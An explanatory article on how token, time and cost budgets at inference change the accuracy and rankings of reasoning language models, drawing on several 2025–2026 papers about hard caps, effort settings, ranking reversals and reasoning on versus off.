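# How limits on inference tokens and time change which AI model is safest and most capable

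## What a budget limit does to a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps raise accuracy on mathematics, programming and other multi-step work, but they also take time and cost money, so operators usually limit them. An *inference budget* is the most tokens, time or money that a model may use on one task. The ranking of two models can reverse when the budget is tightened, so a comparison of their capabilities is incomplete unless it states the budget. Whether the budget also changes which model is safer is less well established.

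### Tokens, time and money

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The software runs the whole network once to produce each token, then adds that token to the text before the next run. A reasoning model uses this loop to write a *reasoning trace*, which holds the intermediate steps, and then the final answer. Both usually draw on a single token allowance, so a long trace can use up the tokens that the answer needed. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem.

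A reasoning model might be asked how many rolls a baker sells if she fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells all but 23. Its trace might read, "10 × 12 is 120, 4 × 12 is 48, so 168. 23 are left over, so 168 − 23 = 145. Check: 145 + 23 = 168. Good." It then answers, "She sells 145 rolls." The trace and answer total perhaps 70 tokens, most of them in the trace. Traces for harder problems can be much longer. OpenAI's developer guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

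*Latency* is the time between the request and the answer. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* calculates it as the time to the first token plus the average time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens generated. If the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, the baker's question takes about two seconds and a trace of 20,000 tokens takes nearly seven minutes. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship on a single Nvidia A800 processor and found that latency rose linearly with output tokens, while the length of the question made almost no difference. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives a similar rule of thumb, that halving the output may roughly halve the latency.

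Cost also rises with the token count. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though it does not show them to the customer. Anthropic's product page for its leading public model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At that output price, a 20,000-token trace costs 80 cents, and the one-sentence answer after it costs a small fraction of a cent. Anthropic's customers can also pay double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast.

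### Who sets the limit

Companies set limits to control spending. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget early in 2026 and then restricted employees to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool. A monthly cap gives employees a reason to consider how much each task costs, even though it doesn't set a limit per task.

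On a device, the limit is more often a deadline. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) describes simulated missions in which a robot must act on a language model's decision before a time limit runs out. Full reasoning reduced wrong decisions from 25% to 1% in a task involving signs and from 37% to 2% in a delivery task. It also met the time requirements on a desktop computer and on an idle Orin, a small computer used in robots. When the Orin was loaded with other work, full reasoning made too many missions late, and only a 256-token budget remained workable for the sign task. The workable budget therefore depended on the computer's other work. The problem is harsher in laboratory automation. *Late but Valuable* (2026) points out that a chemical reaction or cell culture continues while the model reasons, and that a late answer can waste the sample, reagents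 and instrument time. The paper therefore measures the value of a reasoning mode when the user discards every late answer.

People who test and compare models also set limits, often without much thought. Their test software needs a maximum response length, and many keep the default.

### Four interventions that are easy to confuse

A *hard cap* is a token limit at which output stops, whether or not the model has given an answer. The operator sets it in the serving software and the prompt does not mention it, so the model writes as it would have without a cap. If the cap falls just after "so 168. 23 are left" in the baker's question and the service hides the trace, the user receives nothing. OpenAI's guide warns that such a reply comes back with the status "incomplete" and may have no visible text, but the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. The company suggests reserving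 at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out.

The benchmark score in that case depends on the grader. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, count every response that hits the cap before a final answer as wrong. The scoring software of Nie and colleagues instead searches the fragment for a marked answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the text, which here is 23. If the cap had fallen a few tokens later, just after "168 − 23 = 145", the software would have marked the model correct for an answer that no user could have seen.

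An *announced limit* is an instruction or signal in the text that the model processes. If someone adds "use at most 20 tokens" to the baker's question, one model may write "14 × 12 − 23 = 145" and stop, while another may use its usual 70 tokens because nothing cuts it off. The user gets 145 either way, but the limit doesn't guarantee how long the answer takes or how much it costs. Sun and colleagues decided against this method for their experiments, citing earlier evidence that length limits in prompts often fail and sometimes make answers worse.

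A more elaborate form exists for agents, which are models that work through many steps and call other software. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of remaining tokens that the company's servers insert into the conversation, visible only to the model. The documentation calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap", since the model may overrun it to finish an action. It also warns that a budget clearly too small for the task can lead the model to decline it, reduce its scope or stop early. An evaluator who counts refusals in a safety test under an announced limit could therefore mistake a refusal caused by the budget for one caused by the content of the request.

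In a *forced answer*, also called early stopping or budget forcing, the software cuts off the trace at a limit and makes the model answer immediately. Sun and colleagues interrupt the model 25 tokens before the budget ends and append "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:", which the model has to continue. (They also tell the model in the prompt that it may be interrupted, but not when, so the method is a little like an announced limit.) If the model is interrupted on the baker's question after "so 168", it may do the subtraction without writing it out and answer 145, or it may repeat the last figure in the trace and answer 168. In both cases the user gets a number on time but can't tell from the reply whether the model calculated it or guessed.

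The fourth intervention is an *effort setting*, a control offered by the developer that changes how much a model tends to reason but sets no limit. It has levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model on low effort still reasons about a sufficiently difficult problem. In the baker example, the model might skip its check at low effort and add a second one at high effort. The user would read "She sells 145 rolls" either way but pay slightly different amounts. Levels are also not equivalent across models. Anthropic says that a given level on its Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. A deployer who wants both brevity and a guaranteed limit has to combine an effort setting with a hard cap.

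A model's accuracy at a given token count can depend heavily on how its output was kept short. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a hard cap of 2,048 tokens. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 62.4%, with a budget of about 8,000 tokens, to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the cap. Versions of the same model that had been trained to reason briefly used about as many tokens as the capped one, but stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original accuracy. A reported accuracy at 2,000 tokens therefore means little unless the tester also says how the output was limited.

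The method used to get an answer out of an unfinished reasoning trace matters less when the token budget is larger. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares four such methods, including forced answering. At 64,000 tokens, all four came within 0.1 percentage points of one another, mainly because few traces were still unfinished at that length, not because the methods had become equally good at using unfinished reasoning.

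### The budget inside a single score

Benchmark results usually appear as one number per model, but that number depends on the budget, even when the budget isn't stated. Verma (2026) gives an extreme example in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. He tested Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model above, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems like the baker's, and changed only the hard cap. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The *truncation rate*, the share of tasks on which the model hits the limit before finishing, fell from 100% to 0.2% over the same range. Verma concludes that a score doesn't cleanly measure capability while many responses still end at the cap.

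Even a generous token cap can cut off some of a model's answers, and the share it cuts off depends on the benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports tests of eight models with a cap of 32,768 tokens. The cap truncated fewer than 1% of answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the four reasoning models hit the cap on 7% to 11% of answers.

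Effort settings are a less visible kind of budget limit. The comparison table on Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2 gives each model's score at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the table, runs at medium effort by default. A customer who keeps that default is reading scores from a setting they do not use, and the table does not show whether the models would rank the same at medium effort.

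### When two curves cross

Testing a model at many budgets produces a curve of accuracy against budget. The curve for a model that writes short solutions might rise early and level off at moderate accuracy. The curve for a model with long traces might stay very low while the cap cuts off most responses, then rise steeply and level off higher. The two curves cross at the *crossover budget*, where both models score the same. A change in which model scores higher, when only the budget changes, is a *ranking reversal*.

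Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested such a pair on GSM8K under a hard token cap. At 256 tokens, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B solved 62.4% of the problems and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B solved 48.6%. At 512 tokens, GPT-OSS led by 79.2% to 76.6%, a gap that could be chance. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS solved 92.3%, and none of the other three models tested solved more than 80.2%. The reversal is real, but these results locate the crossover only roughly, above 256 tokens and probably near 512.

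Models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when their token budget is cut, so their accuracy curves are likely to cross. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Grok model kept 80% to 90% accuracy with 30% of the full token budget, while an OpenAI model dropped to between 10% and 27%. The curves for a single model with reasoning on and off can also cross. In the same paper, DeepSeek-V3.2 at half the budget scored 53% with no written reasoning and 17% with a truncated trace. The budget at which curves cross depends on the task as well as on the models or modes being compared. Nie and colleagues found that it was larger for harder tasks, and they give a formula that estimates it from trace lengths.

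Crossing curves raise three questions for anyone who has to choose a model or vouch for one. The first is whether the ranking of models by capability changes with the budget. It does in the GSM8K case, but how common such reversals are, and how many persist under a different kind of limit, remains open. The second is whether the ranking by safety also changes. This needs separate evidence, because a model that refuses fewer harmful requests when its trace is short has become less safe but may still have the same rank. Scoring is also less straightforward than in arithmetic, since a harmful reply that a cap cuts off halfway can count as a success or a failure depending on the test. The third is whether, if either ranking changes, evaluators should keep publishing one number per model, state the budget alongside it, or report the whole curve.

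## Four open models compared at seven token limits

The GSM8K reversal between LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B comes from a larger experiment on whether the token limit changes how models rank by capability. Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four open models under hard limits of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The other two models were Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B and a small Meta model that the paper calls LLaMA-3 8B (its appendix lists version 3.1). The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every model answered all 2,017 questions at every limit, for a total of 56,476 runs.

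The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and give a final answer in a fixed format, without mentioning the token limit. They set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The experiment did not measure safety.

### The order of the models

On GSM8K, a cap of 64 tokens left no room for a solution, and all four models scored between 0.1% and 1.6%. At 256 tokens, where LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B, LLaMA-3 8B came third with 41.7% and Qwen-3 32B last with 7.7%. By 1,024 tokens the order had settled: GPT-OSS, Qwen, LLaMA-3.3 70B, LLaMA-3 8B. It stayed that way up to 4,096 tokens, where the scores were 94.9%, 91.7%, 77.6% and 67.0%. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree by up to one percentage point on some of these figures, without explanation.)

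The reversal between LLaMA-3.3 70B and Qwen was larger than the change at the top. LLaMA led Qwen by almost 55 points at 256 tokens and trailed it by about 14 points at 4,096. Verma found a likely reason for Qwen's low score at 256 tokens when he ran the smaller Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and the same cap. The reasoning trace used all 256 tokens on every problem, so no reply reached an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

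On the two harder benchmarks, the lead changed at higher token limits. On MATH-500, LLaMA-3.3 70B led from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and GPT-OSS led at 4,096. On GPQA, the smallest model led at 256 and 512 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 1,024, and GPT-OSS led narrowly at 4,096.

### Which reversals are larger than chance

Small leads can arise by luck, particularly on a benchmark of 198 questions. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore compared the top two models at each cap with McNemar's test, which is made for cases where both competitors answer the same questions. The test ignores the questions that both models got right and those that both got wrong, since these favor neither. That leaves *b* questions that only the first model solved and *c* that only the second solved. If the models were equally good, these would split about evenly, like coin tosses. The statistic measures how far the split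 is from even:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If two models were equally good, this value would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time, 6.63 about 1% of the time and 10.83 about 0.1% of the time. The subtracted 1 is a common correction, and the paper's numbers fit this version of the formula.

At 256 tokens on GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B solved 823 problems and GPT-OSS solved 641. The paper reports a statistic of 59.57, which implies that 550 problems were solved by one model but not the other. LLaMA must have solved 366 of these and GPT-OSS 184, compared with 275 each in an even split.

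| Benchmark | Cap | Leader | Runner-up | Scores | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 62.4% to 48.6% | 59.57 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 79.2% to 76.6% | 2.78 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen-3 32B | 92.3% to 80.2% | 86.12 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen-3 32B | 94.9% to 91.7% | 15.86 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | LLaMA-3 8B | 21.3% to 13.5% | 16.41 |
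| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 49.4% to 30.0% | 70.51 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 63.3% to 48.2% | 43.81 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 70.8% to 67.1% | 2.54 |
| GPQA | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 7.1% to 4.5% | 1.07 |
| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 21.2% to 13.6% | 4.56 |
| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.9% to 27.8% | 9.47 |
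| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 51.0% to 50.0% | 0.02 |

To establish a reversal, each model needs a lead that is larger than chance at some cap. GSM8K meets this standard. LLaMA-3.3 70B is clearly ahead at 256 tokens, and by 1,024 tokens GPT-OSS leads it by more than 15 points. The 512-token result is too close to call. (The gap there is 2.6 points. Verma got a difference of 2.5 points on GSM8K without changing a single generated word, just by switching between two reasonable rules for finding the final answer in the text.)

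MATH-500 does not meet the standard. LLaMA's leads are solid, but a gap like the one that puts GPT-OSS first at 4,096 tokens would appear by chance 11% of the time between equally good models. The paper's abstract reports reversals on all three benchmarks at the 1% level, but the tests support a change in first place at that level only on GSM8K.

On GPQA, LLaMA-3 8B's lead at 512 tokens passes the 5% threshold, and the paper calls the small model's rise and fall its most dramatic result. But the small model ranked first with only 7.1% and then 21.2%, so at both limits all four models scored below the 25% that random guessing averages on four-option questions. Scores this low are possible only because an unfinished reply counts as wrong, so they mostly show which model reached a final letter soonest. The 8B model's lead under a tight token limit is therefore not evidence that it has more scientific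 knowledge.

### Ordinary models against reasoning models

Only two of the four models, Qwen-3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, write a separate reasoning trace before answering. The two LLaMA models are ordinary instruction-following models that write out steps because they are prompted to. The paper describes all four as reasoning models, but elsewhere says that it excludes "dedicated reasoning models" because a cap might not limit their hidden reasoning. The reversal on GSM8K is therefore between a fairly brief ordinary model and a reasoning model that needs more tokens. It matters to anyone choosing between those two, but it is little evidence about whether two reasoning models would change places. Qwen and GPT-OSS did not change places on GSM8K, where GPT-OSS beat Qwen at every reported cap from 256 tokens up.

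### Counting only finished answers

Under a hard token cap, a model can score lower than another because it reasons badly or because it runs out of tokens, and the standard score doesn't separate the two. Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off Qwen on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore also compared the models on only the questions that all four finished.

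On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS ranks first when every question counts, but Qwen ranks first, with 86.7%, on the questions that all four models finished. GPT-OSS ranks first overall because it finished more often. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS still leads Qwen on the 1,264 questions that all four finished, by 95.9% to 93.2%. It also leads on GPQA, by 85.9% to 64.8%, although all four finished only 71 of the 198 questions, and those are probably among the easier ones.

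The paper concludes that its main findings survive this check, which is true of GPT-OSS's lead at 4,096 tokens. But it reports no such comparison for low caps, where it warns that there are few questions all four models finished. LLaMA's lead at 256 tokens, the other half of the reversal, may therefore be due purely to finishing sooner. The cause doesn't matter to a user whose service stops at 256 tokens, since an unfinished answer is useless, but it matters to anyone who reads the reversal as a change in how well the models reason.

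### Do models lose correct answers when the cap rises?

The paper's other main claim is about "overthinking", in which further reasoning replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The share of questions that a model got right at one cap and wrong at a higher one ranged from 3.6% (GPT-OSS on GSM8K) to 25.8% (LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA). Leaving out replies that hit the cap lowers the second figure to 19.1%. The paper cites a total of 1,193 pairs of runs as "concrete evidence" of overthinking. In each pair, the model finished its answer both times but was right only at the lower cap.

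They can't be evidence of that if the decoding was deterministic. The cap was not in the prompt and plays no part in the model's calculations, so it can only determine where the text stops. If a model needs 70 tokens to answer the question about the baker's rolls, it writes the same 70 tokens whether the cap is 256 or 4,096. A higher cap could do harm if a model gave the right answer, kept writing, and changed the answer after the point where the lower cap would have cut it off. But that reply would have hit the lower cap, and the 1,193 pairs exclude such replies.

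So the model must have written different text in the two runs for some reason other than the cap. This can happen even at a temperature of zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms. When software serves many requests together, that order depends partly on how many there are. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of zero-temperature decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy and answer length varied, but almost all of the variation disappeared when the software calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

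Verma measured how much such details matter on GSM8K. Changing the implementation of the attention calculation altered the text of 52% to 55% of Qwen3-8B's replies, while repeated runs with the same implementation differed on fewer than 1%. In a separate test with three models, Verma switched on prefix caching, which reuses stored calculations when prompts begin with the same text. This turned 1.1% to 2.0% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.1% to 2.9% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed.

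Guedes de Souza and Panisson had less control than that, because they sent their questions to commercial online services. Their appendix lists three providers for LLaMA-3 8B and two for Qwen. Differences between providers could help explain why LLaMA-3 8B accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs. But the number of providers can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen has the fewest pairs, 78, and LLaMA-3.3 70B has 297 although only one company served it.

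Two other observations in the paper fit random variation at least as well as overthinking. First, between 86% and 94% of the affected questions caused trouble for only one of the four models, as expected if small numerical differences change whichever answers are finely balanced in a given model. Second, most of the losses appear at caps of 1,024 tokens or more, where there are more finished answers to lose. Counting the finished answers that went from wrong to right as the cap rose would help test this explanation, since random variation should produce plenty of them, but the paper counts only the losses.

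Verma ran a cleaner version of this experiment, with one model on one piece of serving software. When he raised the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-8B got 197 more right, and none of its right answers became wrong. He then compared caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens on all 1,319 problems. Seven answers changed, including one that went from right to wrong, but none went from wrong to right. The average reply grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because nearly all replies ended long before either cap. The test covered only one small model on easy problems, with its reasoning switched off, but the results are what we would expect if a cap only cuts text short.

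Much larger caps can have the same effect. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) compares limits of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens for a newer Qwen model processing many items in one request. In the paper's core setting, the higher limit sharply reduced the number of invalid outputs and so raised overall accuracy, while accuracy among valid outputs stayed about the same. These results don't show that long reasoning is harmless. Testing that would require making the model reason for longer, which an unannounced cap doesn't do.

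### Choosing a model for each question

If different models solve different questions, an operator could do better by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. Guedes de Souza and Panisson estimate the upper limit of this approach by counting a question as solved if at least one of the four models solved it. On GSM8K, this upper limit was 16.9 points above the best single model at 256 tokens, but only 3.5 points above it at 4,096. GPT-OSS solved 184 problems that LLaMA-3.3 70B did not, and these account for about 14 of the 16.9 points.

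On GPQA, the ideal choice added 27.8 points at 4,096 tokens, but some of that gain is luck. If four models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 68% of the questions, but no real system could pick out the correct guesses.

The researchers then built a router, a program that picks a model without seeing the answers. For each model, they trained a predictor of whether it would answer a question correctly, based on the cap, simple features such as the question's length and use of mathematical notation, and a numerical summary of the question's meaning. The router sent each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success. It was trained on GSM8K and MATH-500 and tested on GPQA. Averaged over the seven caps, it scored 22.9%, compared with 20.3% for using one chosen model at each cap and 39.2% for the ideal choice, recovering 14.1% of the possible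 gain.

The router's modest success depends on a weak baseline. Sending every question to GPT-OSS scored 23.4%, more than the router did. The router's advantage over the baseline came mostly at middling token limits. At 1,024 tokens, the router scored 40.9% and the baseline 27.8%, exactly the scores of LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS respectively at that limit. The router may simply have sent every question to LLaMA there, while the baseline sent every question to GPT-OSS.

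Removing information about the token cap raised the router's GPQA score from 22.9% to 24.2%. But when the researchers trained and tested within a single benchmark, including that information improved scores by 5.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on GPQA. Their explanation is that the link between cap and success differs by subject, so what the predictors had learned from mathematics led to worse predictions on science. For example, at 1,024 tokens GPT-OSS is far ahead on GSM8K but 13 points behind LLaMA on GPQA. An operator who wants to choose models by token budget would need test results from the subject in question.

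### Six newer models

Stronger evidence on reasoning models comes from an appendix to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, which reports a test of six newer models in September 2026. Each model answered 1,288 competition mathematics problems: 30 from AIME, 83 from the easier AMC contests, the 500 in MATH-500 and 675 from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems. The limit of 256,000 tokens restricted none of the models. The researchers then simulated each smaller limit by marking as wrong any reply that exceeded it.

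This method avoids the problem of server variation. Every cap uses the same set of replies, so a model's score can't fall as the cap rises, and any reversal in the models' ranking must come from the replies' length and correctness. The table gives average accuracy in percent and lists the models in order of how many tokens they used without a cap.

| Model | Mean tokens, no limit | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | No limit |
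|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 4,844 | 6.9 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (Alibaba) | 8,619 | 7.6 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 12,125 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 49.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Hunyuan 3 (Tencent) | 12,384 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 46.3 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 13,907 | 25.8 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
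| Qwen-3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | 18,099 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 55.9 | 80.0 | 92.2 |

Qwen-3.6-Plus ranks first without a token limit but last at all six caps. Step-3.5-Flash ranks first at 1K and 2K tokens and last without a limit. Gemini 3 Flash leads from 4K to 32K. A buyer who chose Qwen-3.6-Plus for its score without a limit, then capped it at 16K tokens, would get a score more than 34 points below Gemini's at the same cap.

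Qwen's lead over Gemini in the final column is 11 problems out of 1,288 and could easily be chance. Step-3.5-Flash and Gemini clearly do switch places, with Step ahead by about 240 problems at 1K tokens and Gemini ahead by about 240 at 16K. The paper reports no significance test for these pairs, but McNemar's statistic would exceed 100 at both limits regardless of which problems each model solved. This reversal between two reasoning models is far clearer than any in the four-model experiment.

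The paper's main conclusion from this test is that models that use fewer tokens when unrestricted lose less accuracy as the limit tightens. Gemini, which used the fewest tokens, lost one point at the 16K limit, while Qwen-3.6-Plus, which used the most, lost 36. A model's accuracy without a limit poorly predicted how much it would lose.

Average length is also only a rough guide. Step-3.5-Flash used more tokens on average than any model except Qwen-3.6-Plus, yet it led at the two lowest caps. The paper's explanation is that Step writes briefly on easy problems and at great length on hard ones, averaging 4,502 tokens on MATH-500 and 31,432 on AIME. That doesn't fully explain the result, because Gemini averaged even fewer tokens on MATH-500 (2,830) but solved only 16.4% of those problems at 1K, compared with 48.6% for Step. The score at a given cap depends on the share of problems for which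 a model's reply is both correct and short enough to fit, which an average can hide. Nie and colleagues' formula for the crossover budget starts from the same idea.

The effect of a token limit also depends heavily on problem difficulty. At 4K tokens, Gemini still solved 82.2% of MATH-500 but only 20.0% of AIME, and three of the six models solved no AIME problems. The averages in the table mostly reflect MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which supply more than 90% of the problems. With harder problems, the limits at which one model overtakes another would probably be higher.

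Cutting replies off afterwards is equivalent to a hard cap. Telling a model its limit in the prompt can give a different result, though in this paper it made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored 35.1% with an instruction to think for at most 2,048 tokens and 31.1% when the 2K cap was applied afterwards.

The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from a looser limit. It scored 54.4% when instructed to stay under 2,048 tokens and 88.0% with a budget of 8K, although its average reply grew only from 1,586 to 2,581 tokens. This affects one of the paper's headline results, in which the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to reason briefly, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 54.4% with about the same number of tokens. The Qwen model had a hard cap of 8,192 tokens, while Gemini was instructed to stay under 2,048. With 8K for both, Gemini wins by 25 points. The paper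 acknowledges this and presents lower cost as its model's main advantage.

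## One model with its reasoning switched on or off

When the ranking of two models reverses, the cause is unclear because the models can differ in training, size and style as well as in the length of their reasoning traces. A cleaner test compares one model with its reasoning trace on and off, which some models allow without changing the network. Nie and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen models in both modes under the same hard caps.

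With reasoning off, the model skips the reasoning trace but can still write out its working in the answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's replies in this mode averaged about 150 tokens, enough for several lines of arithmetic. The comparison is therefore between short and long working.

### The same network under the same cap

With a limit of 512 tokens per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 93.1% of GSM8K problems with reasoning off and 56.9% with it on. At a limit of 256 tokens, the scores were 87.5% and 18.0%. The reasoning mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it also reached 93.1%. It used an average of 744 tokens per problem at that limit, compared with 153 with reasoning off.

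The table gives this model's accuracy, in percent, on two harder benchmarks. BBH here refers to five tasks, with 1,187 questions in total, from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The five tasks cover true-or-false expressions, causes, dates, logical deduction and objects that change places.

| Benchmark | Cap | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 512 | 40.6 | 6.2 |
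| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 59.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4 | 54.8 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| BBH | 256 | 49.9 | 16.6 |
| BBH | 512 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| BBH | 1,024 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH | 2,048 | 75.1 | 86.0 |

On MATH-500, the two modes have drawn level by 4,096 tokens, but the 2.4-point lead for reasoning there is not firm. In a separate run on another type of processor, with a different random seed, the reasoning mode scored 44.0% at 2,048 tokens instead of 54.8%. (The MATH-500 figures for 512 and 1,024 tokens come from that other type of processor.)

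BBH shows the clearest reversal. With reasoning on, the model got about 390 fewer questions right than with it off at 256 tokens, but about 130 more at 2,048. Results varied widely by task. On the task about objects that change places, the model scored 88.8% with reasoning off and 0.8% with it on at 256 tokens. Reasoning was 16 points ahead on the task about dates at 1,024 tokens, but was still behind on the task about causes at 2,048.

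These gaps come mostly from unfinished replies. At 256 tokens on GSM8K, the cap cut off 98.6% of the replies with reasoning on, and the few that finished were all correct. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the replies that the cap cut off, 31.8% still counted as correct, because the scoring software accepts a number from an unfinished trace. If every unfinished reply counted as wrong, the reasoning mode would score about 37% instead of 56.9%. (The paper gives a figure below 6% for scoring without such recovery, but that seems to require an explicit final-answer marker, which most of the finished replies also lacked.)

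Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested the same explanation on other models, setting their hypotheses and analysis before they ran the main tests. They compared reasoning capped at 512 tokens with reasoning off for four small open models on three benchmarks. Reasoning off scored higher in 7 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. In all seven, most of the gain came from questions on which capped reasoning had produced no readable answer.

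On GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B scored a net 10.8 points higher with reasoning off than with capped reasoning. Turning reasoning off gained 19.7 points on questions where only that mode gave a readable answer. It lost 5.3 points on questions where only capped reasoning did, and 3.6 points on questions where both did, so reasoning was slightly better when both modes gave an answer. The two modes had different token caps (1,500 with reasoning off), so the results show where the gain came from but not how large it would be at a matched budget.

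### Accuracy as a sum of two parts

Nie and colleagues turn this explanation into a formula. A reply either finishes within the cap or doesn't, so the overall accuracy is a weighted average over the two groups:

accuracy = F × C + (1 − F) × U

*F* is the share of replies that finish within the cap, *C* is the accuracy of the finished replies, and *U* is the accuracy of the unfinished ones. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at 512 tokens, this gives

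0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%,

which is the observed score. The match is not evidence for anything, because any score splits this way once someone has measured the three quantities. The formula is useful if *C* and *U* stay roughly constant as the cap changes. A tester could then measure them at one cap, estimate *F* at another from the lengths of the traces, and predict the score there.

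The formula predicted scores well on BBH and badly on MATH-500. Using *C* and *U* from the 512-token test, it predicted the BBH score to within 4.3 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048. On MATH-500, using values from the 1,024-token test, it missed the 2,048-token score by about 12 points. Between those two limits, *U* rose from 17.8% to 36.5%, presumably because longer fragments more often contain the right number. *C* fell from 100% to 78.7%, but the 100% was based on a single finished reply out of 500.

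*C* tends to fall as the cap rises because the problems that finish first are usually the easy ones. The 99.0% at 512 tokens on GSM8K covers only the quickest third of the problems, so it is not a good estimate of accuracy on the rest.

### Where the two modes draw level

The crossover budget follows from the same formula. Let *N* be the model's accuracy with reasoning off. The two modes score the same when

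F × C + (1 − F) × U = N.

Collecting the terms in *F* gives F × (C − U) = N − U, so the share of traces that must finish is

F = (N − U) / (C − U).

The crossover budget is the cap at which that share of traces finishes. If unfinished replies are always wrong, *U* is zero and the condition becomes F = N / C. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, N / C is 93.1% / 99.0%, or about 94%. Roughly 93% of its traces finish within 2,048 tokens, which is consistent with the tie observed at that cap.

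This condition is hard to meet when the mode without reasoning already solves 93% of the problems, because nearly all the traces have to finish. On BBH, accuracy without reasoning levels off at 75.1%, so only about 71% of the traces have to finish if *C* is 95.0% and *U* is 27.5%, the values measured at 512 tokens.

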